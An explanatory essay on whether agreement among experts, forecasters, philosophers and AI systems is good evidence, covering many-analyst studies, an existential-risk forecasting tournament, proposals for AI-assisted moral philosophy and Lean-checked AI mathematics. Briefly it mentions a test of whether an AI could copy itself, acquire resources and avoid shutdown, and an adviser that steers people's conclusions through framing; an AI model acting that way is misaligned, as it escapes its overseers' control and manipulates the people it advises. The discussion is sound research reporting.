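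If every doctor hears every result, all ten give up for good if the treatment fails for at least six of the first ten patients, which has a 17% chance of happening. Suppose instead that the doctors sit in a ring and each hears only her own results and those of her two neighbours. For everyone to give up, every doctor must have heard of at least two more failures than successes. Since each result reaches only three doctors, this requires at least seven more failures than successes overall. The chance of that ever happening is $(2/3)^7$, or less than 6%. The disadvantage is that each doctor learns from three patients in the first round instead of ten.

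In a later paper, Zollman suggested that something similar happened in research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, the American doctor E. D. Palmer published a study of more than a thousand patients in which he found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right.

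*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, tests how general Zollman's result is. It finds that limiting communication helps only for some parameter values, mainly when there are few scientists, each collects little data and the two options are almost equally good. In the example with the ten doctors, if each treated 20 patients in a round instead of one, the chance of all of them giving up after the first round would be only about 0.2% even with full communication, so a ring could improve very little on that. The model gives a reason to ask whether a field stopped testing an idea early and on little evidence, but it doesn't show that scientists should generally talk to each other less.

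### The same data in many hands

All these models assume something about how experts reason. Over the past decade, researchers have also tested whether experts agree by giving many teams the same data and the same question.

In *Many analysts, one data set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 61 analysts in 29 teams the same data set and asked whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against darker-skinned players and nine did not. The analysts had no obvious reason to favour a particular answer, and Silberzahn and colleagues concluded that such variation may be hard to avoid even for honest experts.

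Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues found more mixed results in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020). Seventy teams tested nine hypotheses on brain scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant effect, and for three others almost none did. For each of the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. The teams' underlying maps of brain activity were often more similar than their conclusions, because a small difference near the cut-off for significance can change whether an effect counts as significant.

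Nate Breznau and colleagues reported less agreement in a 2022 study in which 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. The organisers recorded each team's analytical choices, but these explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

Projects like these may exaggerate the problem if their organisers pick questions on which they expect analysts to differ. To address this, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each. Of the 504 new analyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.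 All the analysts supported the original claim in only 34 of the 100 studies, though most did in 80.

They agreed less about the size of the effects. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. The new estimates were usually smaller, with a mean of 0.49 compared with 0.73 for the originals. This could mean the original researchers favoured large effects, or the people checking their work favoured small ones. Self-rated expertise made no visible difference. Claims from experiments held up better than those from observational data, which probably leave analysts more choices.

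Aczel and colleagues note that they had to leave out studies whose data they could not obtain or whose published results they could not reproduce. The analysts also knew the original claim, which may have influenced them. Both could make the agreement look higher than it is, though some analysts may have wanted to find something different.

A reader who sees one published analysis usually can't tell whether others would have reached the same conclusion. Knowing that five analysts agree protects her against one analyst's odd choices, but not against faults in the data they all used.

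### Months of argument

The analysts in these projects mostly worked separately, and might have agreed if they had discussed their reasons. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion leads to agreement, using questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts alone and in teams over four stages, and earned rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

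In the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Neither group changed the other's views much in the four months.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group, all of them experts, lowered its estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25% to 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, raised theirs from 0.1% to 0.12%. The odds the two groups gave still differed by a factor of about 200.

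The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. The groups differed much less about the long term. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, large falls in population and widespread misery.

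By Aumann's theorem, people who share a prior and know each other's probabilities in the required sense can't hold probabilities that differ by a factor of 200. So either these people had different priors or they did not fully trust each other's reasoning. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other often disagree about probabilities. He noted that this might be evidence against equal priors, but also that such people may suspect each other of systematic biases.

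The Forecasting Research Institute now has results for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Participants' accuracy on these questions also had little to do with how much danger they saw in the long run. So the results so far give little reason to prefer one group's view of 2100 to the other's.

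Both groups expected slower progress in AI than happened. Superforecasters gave a chance of about 2%, and experts about 9%, that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. A single surprise doesn't prove that a forecast of 9% was unreasonable, but both groups also underestimated progress on several other AI tests. They agreed that rapid progress was unlikely, and they were wrong. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters on these questions, but that doesn't show that they are right about extinction, which depends on much besides the speed of progress.

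### Do philosophers converge?

Philosophers have argued about some questions for more than two thousand years, so a lack of time can't be why they still disagree. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that philosophers as a group have not converged to the truth on the big questions, such as whether we have free will and how the mind relates to the body. He pointed to surveys showing that philosophers have not come to agree on most of these questions, and reasoned that a group can't have converged to the truth if its members still disagree, even if some of them have found it. He contrasted this with mathematics and the natural sciences, where nearly all experts now accept answers to many of the large questions of a century ago.

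David Bourget and Chalmers carried out a new survey in 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, and 1,785 philosophers took part. The table gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer. The other respondents gave different answers or had no opinion, and on ethics some chose more than one theory.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is there a world outside our minds that we can know about? | yes 80%, nothing exists outside minds 7%, we can't know 5% |
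| Does God exist? | no 67%, yes 19% |
| Do we have free will? | yes, even if earlier causes determine our choices 59%; yes, but only if they don't 19%; no 11% |
| Is the mind physical? | yes 52%, no 32% |
| What makes actions right? | virtue 37%, duties or rules 32%, consequences 31% |

There is a clear majority on the first three questions, and few philosophers are sceptics about the external world. But it isn't obvious whose opinions should count. In the earlier 2009 PhilPapers survey, more than 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of philosophers in general. The specialists may know better arguments, or religious people may be more likely to choose that specialism, and we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

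Chalmers thought that philosophers fail to agree partly because of how they argue. A mathematical proof starts from axioms that everyone accepts, but an argument for a bold philosophical conclusion nearly always has some premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much. Studying the argument helps philosophers understand their disagreement better, but doesn't necessarily end it. Similarly, people in the tournament on AI came to understand the other side's reasons without accepting them.

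Several philosophers think this view is too pessimistic. Daniel Stoljar, in *Philosophical Progress* (2017), argued that people confuse topics with questions. Philosophers still discuss the mind, as they did in the seventeenth century, but they have settled some of the earlier questions about it and moved on to others. Some fields, such as physics and psychology, also left philosophy as they became more settled, so what remains is bound to look unsettled.

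Chalmers accepts that philosophers have made progress on smaller questions, especially on which theories fail and what follows from what. A standard example is Edmund Gettier's 1963 argument that a justified true belief need not be knowledge. If you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, you have a justified true belief about the time, but you don't seem to know it. Most philosophers regard such cases as decisive, but about 24% of respondents to the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards the view that knowledge is justified true belief.

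The replies show that philosophers learn things, but someone who wants to know whether the mind is physical still has a problem. If it is, about a third of these philosophers favour the wrong answer, and if it isn't, about half do. So a thorough philosophical education doesn't reliably lead people to the truth on that question.

### How much to infer from agreement and disagreement

The value of agreement as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. By Bayes' rule, agreement multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by

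$$\frac{P(\text{experts agree on it} \mid \text{it is true})}{P(\text{experts agree on it} \mid \text{it is false})}$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared mistake would lead all the experts to accept a claim if it were false. Even if they were certain to accept it if it were true, their agreement could multiply the odds that it is true by at most 20, however many experts there are. The same limit applies to a panel of AI models that tend to make the same mistakes. To get stronger evidence, we have to make a shared mistake less likely, and adding experts with the same training and data won't do that.

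The case for atoms shows how agreement can be good evidence. In 1913 the French physicist Jean Perrin compared more than a dozen estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The estimates came from phenomena as different as the jiggling of tiny particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay, yet they were all close to one another. If atoms did not exist, it would be very hard to explain why such different measurements gave nearly the same number. An error in the theory of how light scatters, for instance, would have spoiled the estimate from the sky but not the one from particles in water.

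Agreement is also stronger evidence when experts would soon find out if they were wrong. Meteorologists who agree that it will rain tomorrow have made thousands of similar forecasts and seen how they turned out. The forecasters in the tournament have no such record for human extinction.

Philosophers disagree about how people should respond when someone equally capable reaches a different conclusion. David Christensen imagines two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, working out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. It would be odd for either to remain confident without checking again, since neither has reason to think that the other made the mistake. Philosophers called conciliationists think we should respond similarly whenever someone equally well informed and able disagrees with us. Their opponents give most weight to what the evidence supports.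 If one friend did the sum correctly, she had a good reason for her answer and the other did not, but this doesn't help her much unless she can tell that she is the one who got it right.

Conciliationism also seems to imply that its own supporters should be less confident of it, because able and well-informed philosophers reject it. This suggests that it can't be a rule to follow without exception. It doesn't make the view false, though, and the view still seems right about the restaurant bill.

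Giving both sides of a disagreement equal weight may not settle what to believe, because there are different ways to combine their estimates. In the follow-up on AI, the two groups put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and 0.12%. Averaging these probabilities gives about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds, another common way of combining forecasts, gives about 1.7%. Without evidence about which group is more reliable on questions of this kind, the disagreement is a reason not to be very confident in any precise figure. It doesn't make every figure equally reasonable, since neither group thought that catastrophe was more likely than not.

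## Would longer reflection with AI advisers settle questions that nobody can check?

People will be able to check some of the forecasts about AI by 2030 and see whose were closer, but waiting won't settle whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. Two people can agree about how much the pigs suffer and how many patients the research saves, and still disagree about whether it is right. Much of ethics and much of the rest of philosophy are like this.

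It is hard to tell who is good at ethics, because there is no record of results to check, as there is for weather forecasters. If someone claimed to be twice as good at ethics as anyone alive, we could only compare her answers with our own opinions, which are what we wanted her to improve. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that even long-range forecasting is easier to judge, since we can grade forecasters on short-range questions or on old ones. Nobody can be graded this way in ethics. Historians can find out which moral views became popular, but popular views may be wrong.

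Philosophers have argued about many of these questions for centuries without agreeing, perhaps because humans are not very good at philosophy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. An AI adviser might think about a question for the equivalent of a million years and notice every inconsistency in a person's views. Whether that would settle anything depends on how reflection affects people's opinions.

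### Adjusting opinions until they fit

Many moral philosophers say they use a method called reflective equilibrium, which Nelson Goodman proposed in the 1950s and John Rawls later named. You start with judgements you feel fairly sure of and look for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise whichever you are less sure of, and carry on until the principles and judgements fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes David Lewis, who held that intuitions and philosophical theories are both just opinions, and that a philosopher can reasonably aim to bring them into equilibrium.

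Suppose Maya and Tom both believe that doctors should do whatever saves the most lives. Both also believe that a surgeon must not kill a healthy visitor to give his organs to five dying patients. An adviser points out that these beliefs conflict. Maya is surer of the principle, so she decides that the killing would be right if it really had no other bad effects. Tom is surer that the killing would be wrong, so he adds an exception to the principle. Each now has consistent views, but Maya's contradict Tom's. They started with the same two beliefs, knew the same facts and made no mistakes in logic, and differed only in how confident they were of each belief.

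A long-standing objection to reflective equilibrium is that people with different starting points can reach different but equally coherent conclusions. Two simulation studies give this objection some support. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found that a formal model of the method increased agreement but did not lead to a unique result. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model in which every simulated person eventually reaches an equilibrium, but it was surprisingly hard to get a whole community to settle on a small number of them. Neither simulation tests whether real people also have some way of noticing moral truths, which would bring their views closer together.

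The conclusion someone reaches after long reflection may also depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, or on how an adviser words them. Carlsmith describes an AI system that can predict which of two answers a person will give, depending on how it presents the question. Such an adviser could say only true things and still determine the person's conclusion by choosing how to present them.

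### Why AI might be good at philosophy

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), an essay he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. He puts the odds at "maybe 60%" that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

The 60% is his rough personal judgement, not the result of a calculation. It doesn't include the chance that anyone will build such systems, and he says he doesn't know when that would happen. It also doesn't cover whether people would recognise the right answers or act on them. He also makes a weaker claim, that AI systems will probably come closer to the right answers than humans do, even if they don't find them.

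His main argument is that people already know things that nobody can check. We know that stars go on existing after they have receded beyond the visible universe, and that the universe did not spring into existence five minutes ago with false signs of age. He thinks philosophers also know some less obvious things, such as that the best outcome is not simply the one with the highest average wellbeing. Evolution made our ancestors clever for reasons unrelated to philosophy, yet they turned out to be able to do some. Developers can aim for philosophical skill directly, so he expects AI systems to become better at it than people are.

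A reader commenting on Forethought's website objected to the example of the stars, arguing that we believe in the distant stars because physicists built a theory from a lot of evidence about things they could observe, and the theory implies that nothing special happens at the edge of what we can see. That is a good objection to the idea that we know about the stars by thought alone. But it also shows how people can extend a tested theory to a case they can't test, as optimists hope to do in philosophy.

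Bentham's Bulldog adds that AI systems could make progress in philosophy quickly because philosophers rarely need experiments, and that a world with superintelligent AI could devote an enormous amount of thinking to devising better schemes. He concedes that people might need to be able to answer uncheckable questions before they can design a scheme that answers them, which is Chisholm's problem of the criterion again. He also concedes that better reasoning may only make someone's beliefs more consistent, in which case a person who starts from the wrong intuitions could reason flawlessly and stay wrong.

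He doesn't expect improved versions of current chatbots to be enough. He thinks current models answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates but worse than PhD students. Their successors might be better than any human philosopher and still disagree with each other, as human philosophers do. He therefore considers two ways of aiming more directly at the truth.

### A ladder of judges

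In the first proposal, each generation of AI systems trains the next:

1. Human philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on how well they reason. Developers use the grades to improve the systems until they are somewhat better at philosophy than the graders.
2. Those systems grade the next generation, which becomes better still.
3. That generation grades the one after it, and so on.

The proposal works only if judges can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. People often can when the gap is small. Many students can tell that the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit was very good at philosophy, although they couldn't have written his books. If every generation can recognise philosophy slightly better than its own, the quality might eventually become very high. But the reader who objected to the example of the stars also said it was not at all obvious that people are better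 at recognising good philosophy than at doing it. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, also doubted that having systems evaluate their own successors would work as well as the plan requires.

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Anyone can check a completed sudoku, for example. But checking that a chess move is the best one available takes about as much work as finding it, because you have to consider the alternatives and the replies to them. A philosophical argument may be more like the chess move, since whether it is sound depends partly on whether there is a good objection that nobody has thought of yet.

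Mistakes can also build up. If each generation has a 95% chance of choosing a real improvement, independently of the others, the chance that 20 generations all choose correctly is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Later judges might correct a single bad choice, but a fault that all the judges share is more dangerous. If the first judges tend to mistake eloquence for good reasoning, each generation will be more eloquent than the last and get higher marks for it, so the project will look successful even if the reasoning has not improved.

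Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder could fail in two ways. At some level, systems might stop being better at recognising good philosophy than at doing it. Or philosophical skill might not favour one conclusion over another. Perhaps an ideal follower of Kant, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, would be as good a philosopher as an ideal utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to wellbeing. The ladder would then produce better and better philosophers of both kinds. He replies that anyone sufficiently good at biology can see that the theory of evolution is true, and that sufficiently good philosophers may be able to see moral truths in the same way. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because biologists could examine fossils and run breeding experiments.

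He wants the judges to grade reasoning, not conclusions, unless a conclusion is so bad that it is evidence of faulty reasoning, such as that the Earth is flat. In ethics this exception could do a lot of harm. An eighteenth-century slave owner grading essays might have given the case for abolition a low mark because its conclusion seemed that bad to him. On the podcast, Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed a similar danger, that developers who select against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre.

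### Choosing methods by their record

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the second proposal, by the researcher Carl Shulman, is arguably the most promising. It has three steps:

1. Developers train AI systems to reason in different ways. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general theories.
2. They test the systems on questions with known answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
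3. They ask the systems with the best records about philosophy, and trust the answers.

Shulman gave a fuller account in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Developers can already train a system to follow written rules, and some of those rules could be about reasoning. One rule might be to ask whether you would accept the same argument if it favoured the other political side. Researchers could test which rules make answers more accurate and keep those. Shulman wants the final set to be small and simple, since a long enough list could just contain the answers. He would also train an AI to try to get falsehoods past the rules, and improve the rules until it failed. Before relying on the rules in philosophy, he would test them on hard questions from history, such as whether someone with only the data available in 1900 could have forecast quantum mechanics.

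Better reasoning about facts can change moral views, so an AI adviser can undermine a view that rests on a false factual claim without any special skill in ethics. For example, people who wanted to keep women out of a profession used to say that women didn't want to enter it. Shulman points out that if this had been true, there would have been no need to keep them out. Kings also claimed that God had given them the right to rule, which is partly a factual claim about what God did.

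For the disagreements that remain, Shulman's plan assumes that the best ways of reasoning about checkable questions are also the best for uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog admits this may be false, because scientists may succeed mainly by finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He hopes that training a system to superintelligence would also improve its intuitions, since human intuitions are often distorted by biases such as our failure to grasp how large a problem is. If the plan doesn't work, he finds it hard to see how we could be sure that any AI system had found the right answers.

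The statistical guarantee for a doctor choosing among 1,000 prediction rules covered future patients only if they came from the same population as her sample. Questions about right and wrong are outside the population of checkable questions, so no similar guarantee covers them, even for a system with a perfect record on checkable ones. Suppose two systems always give the same answers about facts, but one relies on the intuition that the surgeon must not kill the visitor and the other rejects it. Factual tests can't show which system to believe about the surgeon, because both would get the same score.

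Testing the rules on historical questions would come closer to what we want, because those questions were hard and the evidence at the time was incomplete. But Shulman admits that history provides few independent tests. For example, an AI system that has learned the answer about quantum mechanics has also learned something about whether nuclear weapons are possible. With 1,000 sets of rules and 20 independent tests, the formula that gave the doctor a margin of ten percentage points gives a margin of more than 100 points, which guarantees nothing. With only ten sets of rules, the margin is still 77 points.

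In the comments on Forethought's website, someone who appears to be Adelstein agreed that the plan should probably also test whether the systems get the right answers to uncheckable questions where we are confident which view is right. This is Chisholm's particularism, and it has the same weakness, since Maya and Tom would each fail any system that passed the other's test on the surgeon. A reader suggested also asking whether a system's basic rules of reasoning seem plausible in themselves. People should probably do that, but they would be using their own judgement about what makes philosophy good.

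### Would people with AI advisers come to agree?

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt that longer reflection with AI advisers would settle these questions. The essay asks whether most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and also be motivated to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI advisers to clear up a good deal of disagreement. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a good enough adviser could tell them what the consequences would be. Their doubts are about the disagreements that would remain even if nobody made mistakes of this kind.

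They don't think present agreement is a good guide to whether people would agree after longer reflection. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different goals can agree on them. With much better technology, someone who cares only about pleasure might design a life of unvarying bliss with hardly any desires, which someone who cares about satisfying desires would find almost worthless. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more.

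Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk. If two people start together and each takes steps of equal length in random directions, they will typically be $\sqrt{2n}$ step lengths apart after $n$ steps, which is about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. But if they also move 10% of the way towards some common point before each step, they will typically be only about three step lengths apart, however long they walk. The random walk therefore shows what happens if good arguments don't pull people towards the same view, but it isn't evidence about whether they do. That may depend on whether moral realism is true.

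Moral realists think moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that if realism is true, people are more likely to end up with the same, correct moral beliefs. But the correct view would probably seem very strange, perhaps even alien, to most people, and they might not act on it. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, some will prefer not to learn the truth, just as they may avoid a lecture on how much they should give to charity. Otherwise, people may learn the truth and not act on it. Many people may also restrict their advisers from the start. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken.

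This part of the argument is mostly about whether people would seek and follow the truth, and only partly about whether they could find it. It should worry someone planning for the future of civilisation more than someone who sincerely wants to know whether eating meat is wrong. But even she has no guarantee of finding out, because careful thinking might not lead to the moral facts even if they exist. In the same way, there is a fact about what killed a patient who died in 1850, but we may not be able to discover it.

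If realism is false, there are no independent moral facts to lead people to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill concentrate on subjectivism. In its simplest form, one outcome is better than another exactly when you prefer it. People's preferences differ, so society can't converge on all of them. In a more sophisticated form, what matters is what you would prefer after ideal reflection, which requires a standard for what counts as ideal. If there were one objectively correct way to reflect, everyone might reach the same conclusions, but people who doubt that morality is objective have little reason to believe there is one. If each person uses her own standard, the results will depend on how much weight she gives to intuitions or to simplicity, and on how far she is willing to move from her present views.

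Moorhouse and MacAskill call such choices "free parameters" and think there are a great many of them. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters may disagree about what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer can feel it, and which of the many experiences nobody has had yet would be best. Suppose two people face ten such choices, with an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each. The chance that they agree on all ten is about 35%. With a hundred choices, it is less than one in 30,000.

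Small differences matter so much here because the paper also assumes that only a narrow range of possible futures would achieve most of the value the future could have. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the rest of the argument and still expect people to agree on most of what they care about. Maya and Tom may never agree about the surgeon, but neither thinks torturing people for fun is acceptable.

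Bentham's Bulldog sees an advantage for AI if subjectivism is true. Moral truths would then depend on what people would want after reflecting, and an AI system could in principle discover such facts about people. It might predict what Maya would conclude. But if her conclusion depends on which argument she hears first, she may have several possible conclusions, and predicting each one perfectly wouldn't establish which she should accept.

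### What makes philosophical reasoning good?

The computer engineer Wei Dai, known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, thinks these plans lack something more basic, an understanding of what philosophers are doing and what would count as doing it well. The study of this is called metaphilosophy. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as what people do when they try to answer questions for which they have no established method. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai (2023) says that he has made little progress on the problem and that almost nobody else is working on it. He says one person he knows in AI safety has an idea that they are pretty sure will work, but is too busy to write it up.

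Dai thinks people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. Solomonoff's theory of prediction is impossible to carry out, but it precisely describes how an ideal reasoner might learn from data. Nobody has an equivalent for philosophy. Dai is therefore suspicious of Shulman's plan. The methods of science and philosophy look different, so he would be surprised if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. In an interview with Forethought, he discussed whether AI systems' philosophical competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

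Dai doubts the argument that, because science and philosophy both require intelligence and careful thought, a system with enough of these qualities will be good at both fields. He says that many people in cryptography are highly intelligent and careful, as they have to be, but are not particularly good philosophers. To judge this, though, he has to rely on his own sense of what good philosophy is, and he says nobody can yet explain what that is.

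Another reply is that Dai may be mistaking indecision for uncertainty, since the two can feel much the same. If you don't know whether a coin under a cup shows heads, you are uncertain about a fact and can lift the cup. But there may be no fact to discover about whether to spend the evening on chess or bridge, and more information won't make that choice for you. One of Dai's critics thinks that some disputes about how to do philosophy are like the choice of game. For example, some philosophers talk about objective reasons for action, while others think the phrase has no clear meaning. On the critic's view, you have to pick one approach, and an AI adviser could make the options clearer but couldn't discover which was correct.

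A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* similarly suggested that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Dai replied that this was possible and that he wished more people would study it. Elsewhere he has argued that the view can't be true of all philosophy. If no philosophical claim is true or false, then neither is that one, and nobody has to accept it. This seems right, but it shows only that some philosophical questions have answers, and the question about the surgeon could still have none.

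Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously. If the right way to extend our moral ideas to new cases is partly just our way, he argues, then teaching an AI system to do philosophy may be less like teaching it physics and more like bringing someone up in a particular culture. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to be able to reason as we would on reflection, but thinks it will be harder to make sure that they do. He also admits that different people might reflect in different ways, so someone would have to decide whose way the system should learn. But he says we don't need to settle all this now. People have never known where their moral thinking would lead, and he thinks they only need to take the next few steps well.

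### When differently built systems agree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AI systems separately and trusting them on the subjects where they converge. He is right that they would agree if they were all finding the truth, but they might also agree for other reasons. Shulman compares honest AI systems to scientists of different religions, who all conclude that dinosaurs lived millions of years ago. The scientists' agreement is impressive because they learned conflicting accounts of creation from their religions but studied the same evidence in the rocks.

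AI systems from different companies learn from much the same human writing, so they don't start from conflicting accounts in this way. Bentham's Bulldog himself expects them to pick up many human intuitions from that writing. He notes that current models give the same answer about pointless, intense pain, which is that it's bad. They would probably give that answer even if it weren't a moral fact, because nearly everyone who writes about pain says so. Companies may also train their systems in similar ways, for instance by giving low scores to answers that most people find shocking.

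Suppose you think a moral claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that if it were true, there would be a 90% chance that five AI systems would all accept it. If the claim is common in their training texts, there might be an 80% chance that they would all accept it even if it were false. Their agreement should then raise your probability from 50% to only about 53%. Researchers can measure how often different models make the same mistakes on checkable questions, but to apply that measurement to moral questions, they would have to assume that the models' moral mistakes overlap to a similar extent.

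Agreement would be stronger evidence if the systems had learned from different texts, started from opposing moral views, or agreed on something that most of their texts contradicted. Carlsmith proposes letting AI systems reflect on their ethical views in a safely contained setting and studying what happens. Researchers could give one copy of a system Maya's starting views and another copy Tom's, then present the same arguments to each in various orders. If the copies' conclusions became more similar as systems became more accurate on checkable questions, this would support the optimists by suggesting that good reasoning leads people towards one view. If equally accurate systems still disagreed, or if a system's conclusion depended on which argument it was given first, this would support Moorhouse and MacAskill.

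Neither agreement nor disagreement among the AI systems would be decisive. Systems that still disagree when an experiment ends might have agreed later, and systems that agree may share a mistake with the researchers, who would then be unlikely to notice it.

Researchers could use mathematics to test the ladder's main assumption, because there they can hide the answers from the judges. A weaker system would compare pairs of proofs attempted by stronger systems, and researchers would see how large the gap in ability could be before the judge stopped picking the correct proof. If judges failed when they were only slightly weaker, the ladder would have little chance in philosophy. Success would tell us less about philosophy, because a judge can check a proof line by line, while philosophical arguments often depend on a premise that nobody can check that way.

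Researchers could test Shulman's plan by training AI systems only on texts from before 1700, when few writers condemned slavery outright. They could then see whether the ways of reasoning that did best on factual questions were also the most likely to lead to the conclusion that slavery is wrong. A clear link would be good evidence that skill in reasoning about facts carries over to ethics, at least for people who already consider slavery clearly wrong. If the best and worst reasoners were about equally likely to condemn slavery, that would count against the plan.

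## Can AI-assisted reasoning be checked well enough to guarantee its conclusions?

A person can check a mathematical proof line by line, and so can a computer if someone first writes the proof in a language it can process. Such checking comes closer to a guarantee than any other kind, whether a person or an AI system did the reasoning. But it guarantees less than people often suppose, and most conclusions can't be written as mathematical proofs. To check those, people have to rely on answer keys, debates between AI systems, votes and their own judgement.

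### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs. A small core program checks each proof against a fixed set of logical rules, and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof and however they found it, even if they guessed. The program only has to check the proof it receives, so the halting problem is not an obstacle, as it would be for a program that had to determine whether any given statement has a proof.

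If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the core program or the computer has a fault. The user also has to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't use Lean's "sorry" command, which leaves a gap to fill in later. The axioms are still assumptions. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that the usual kinds of axioms for arithmetic can't prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent, though few mathematicians worry about this.

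A more practical worry is that the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Suppose someone defines a special kind of number but mistakenly writes conditions that no number meets. Lean will then accept a proof that all such numbers are even and a proof that they are all odd, because there are none. The logic is valid, so only a person who reads the definition and knows its purpose can catch the mistake. That is usually much less work than checking the proof. A theorem with a thousand-page proof may need only a page or two of definitions, and a person only has to read those to know what the computer has established.

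### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of results, written largely by a model it had not released. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. The rest had only a written argument. In February, OpenAI had noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such research-level arguments are hard to verify without expert review.

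OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 others to repair proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

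Only three of the 722 manuscripts, less than half of one per cent, have been withdrawn, but this is weak evidence of how many are wrong. Reading hundreds of research papers takes far longer than a day, and some are hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. At the end of November, Infobae still reported the formalised share as about 42%. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean.

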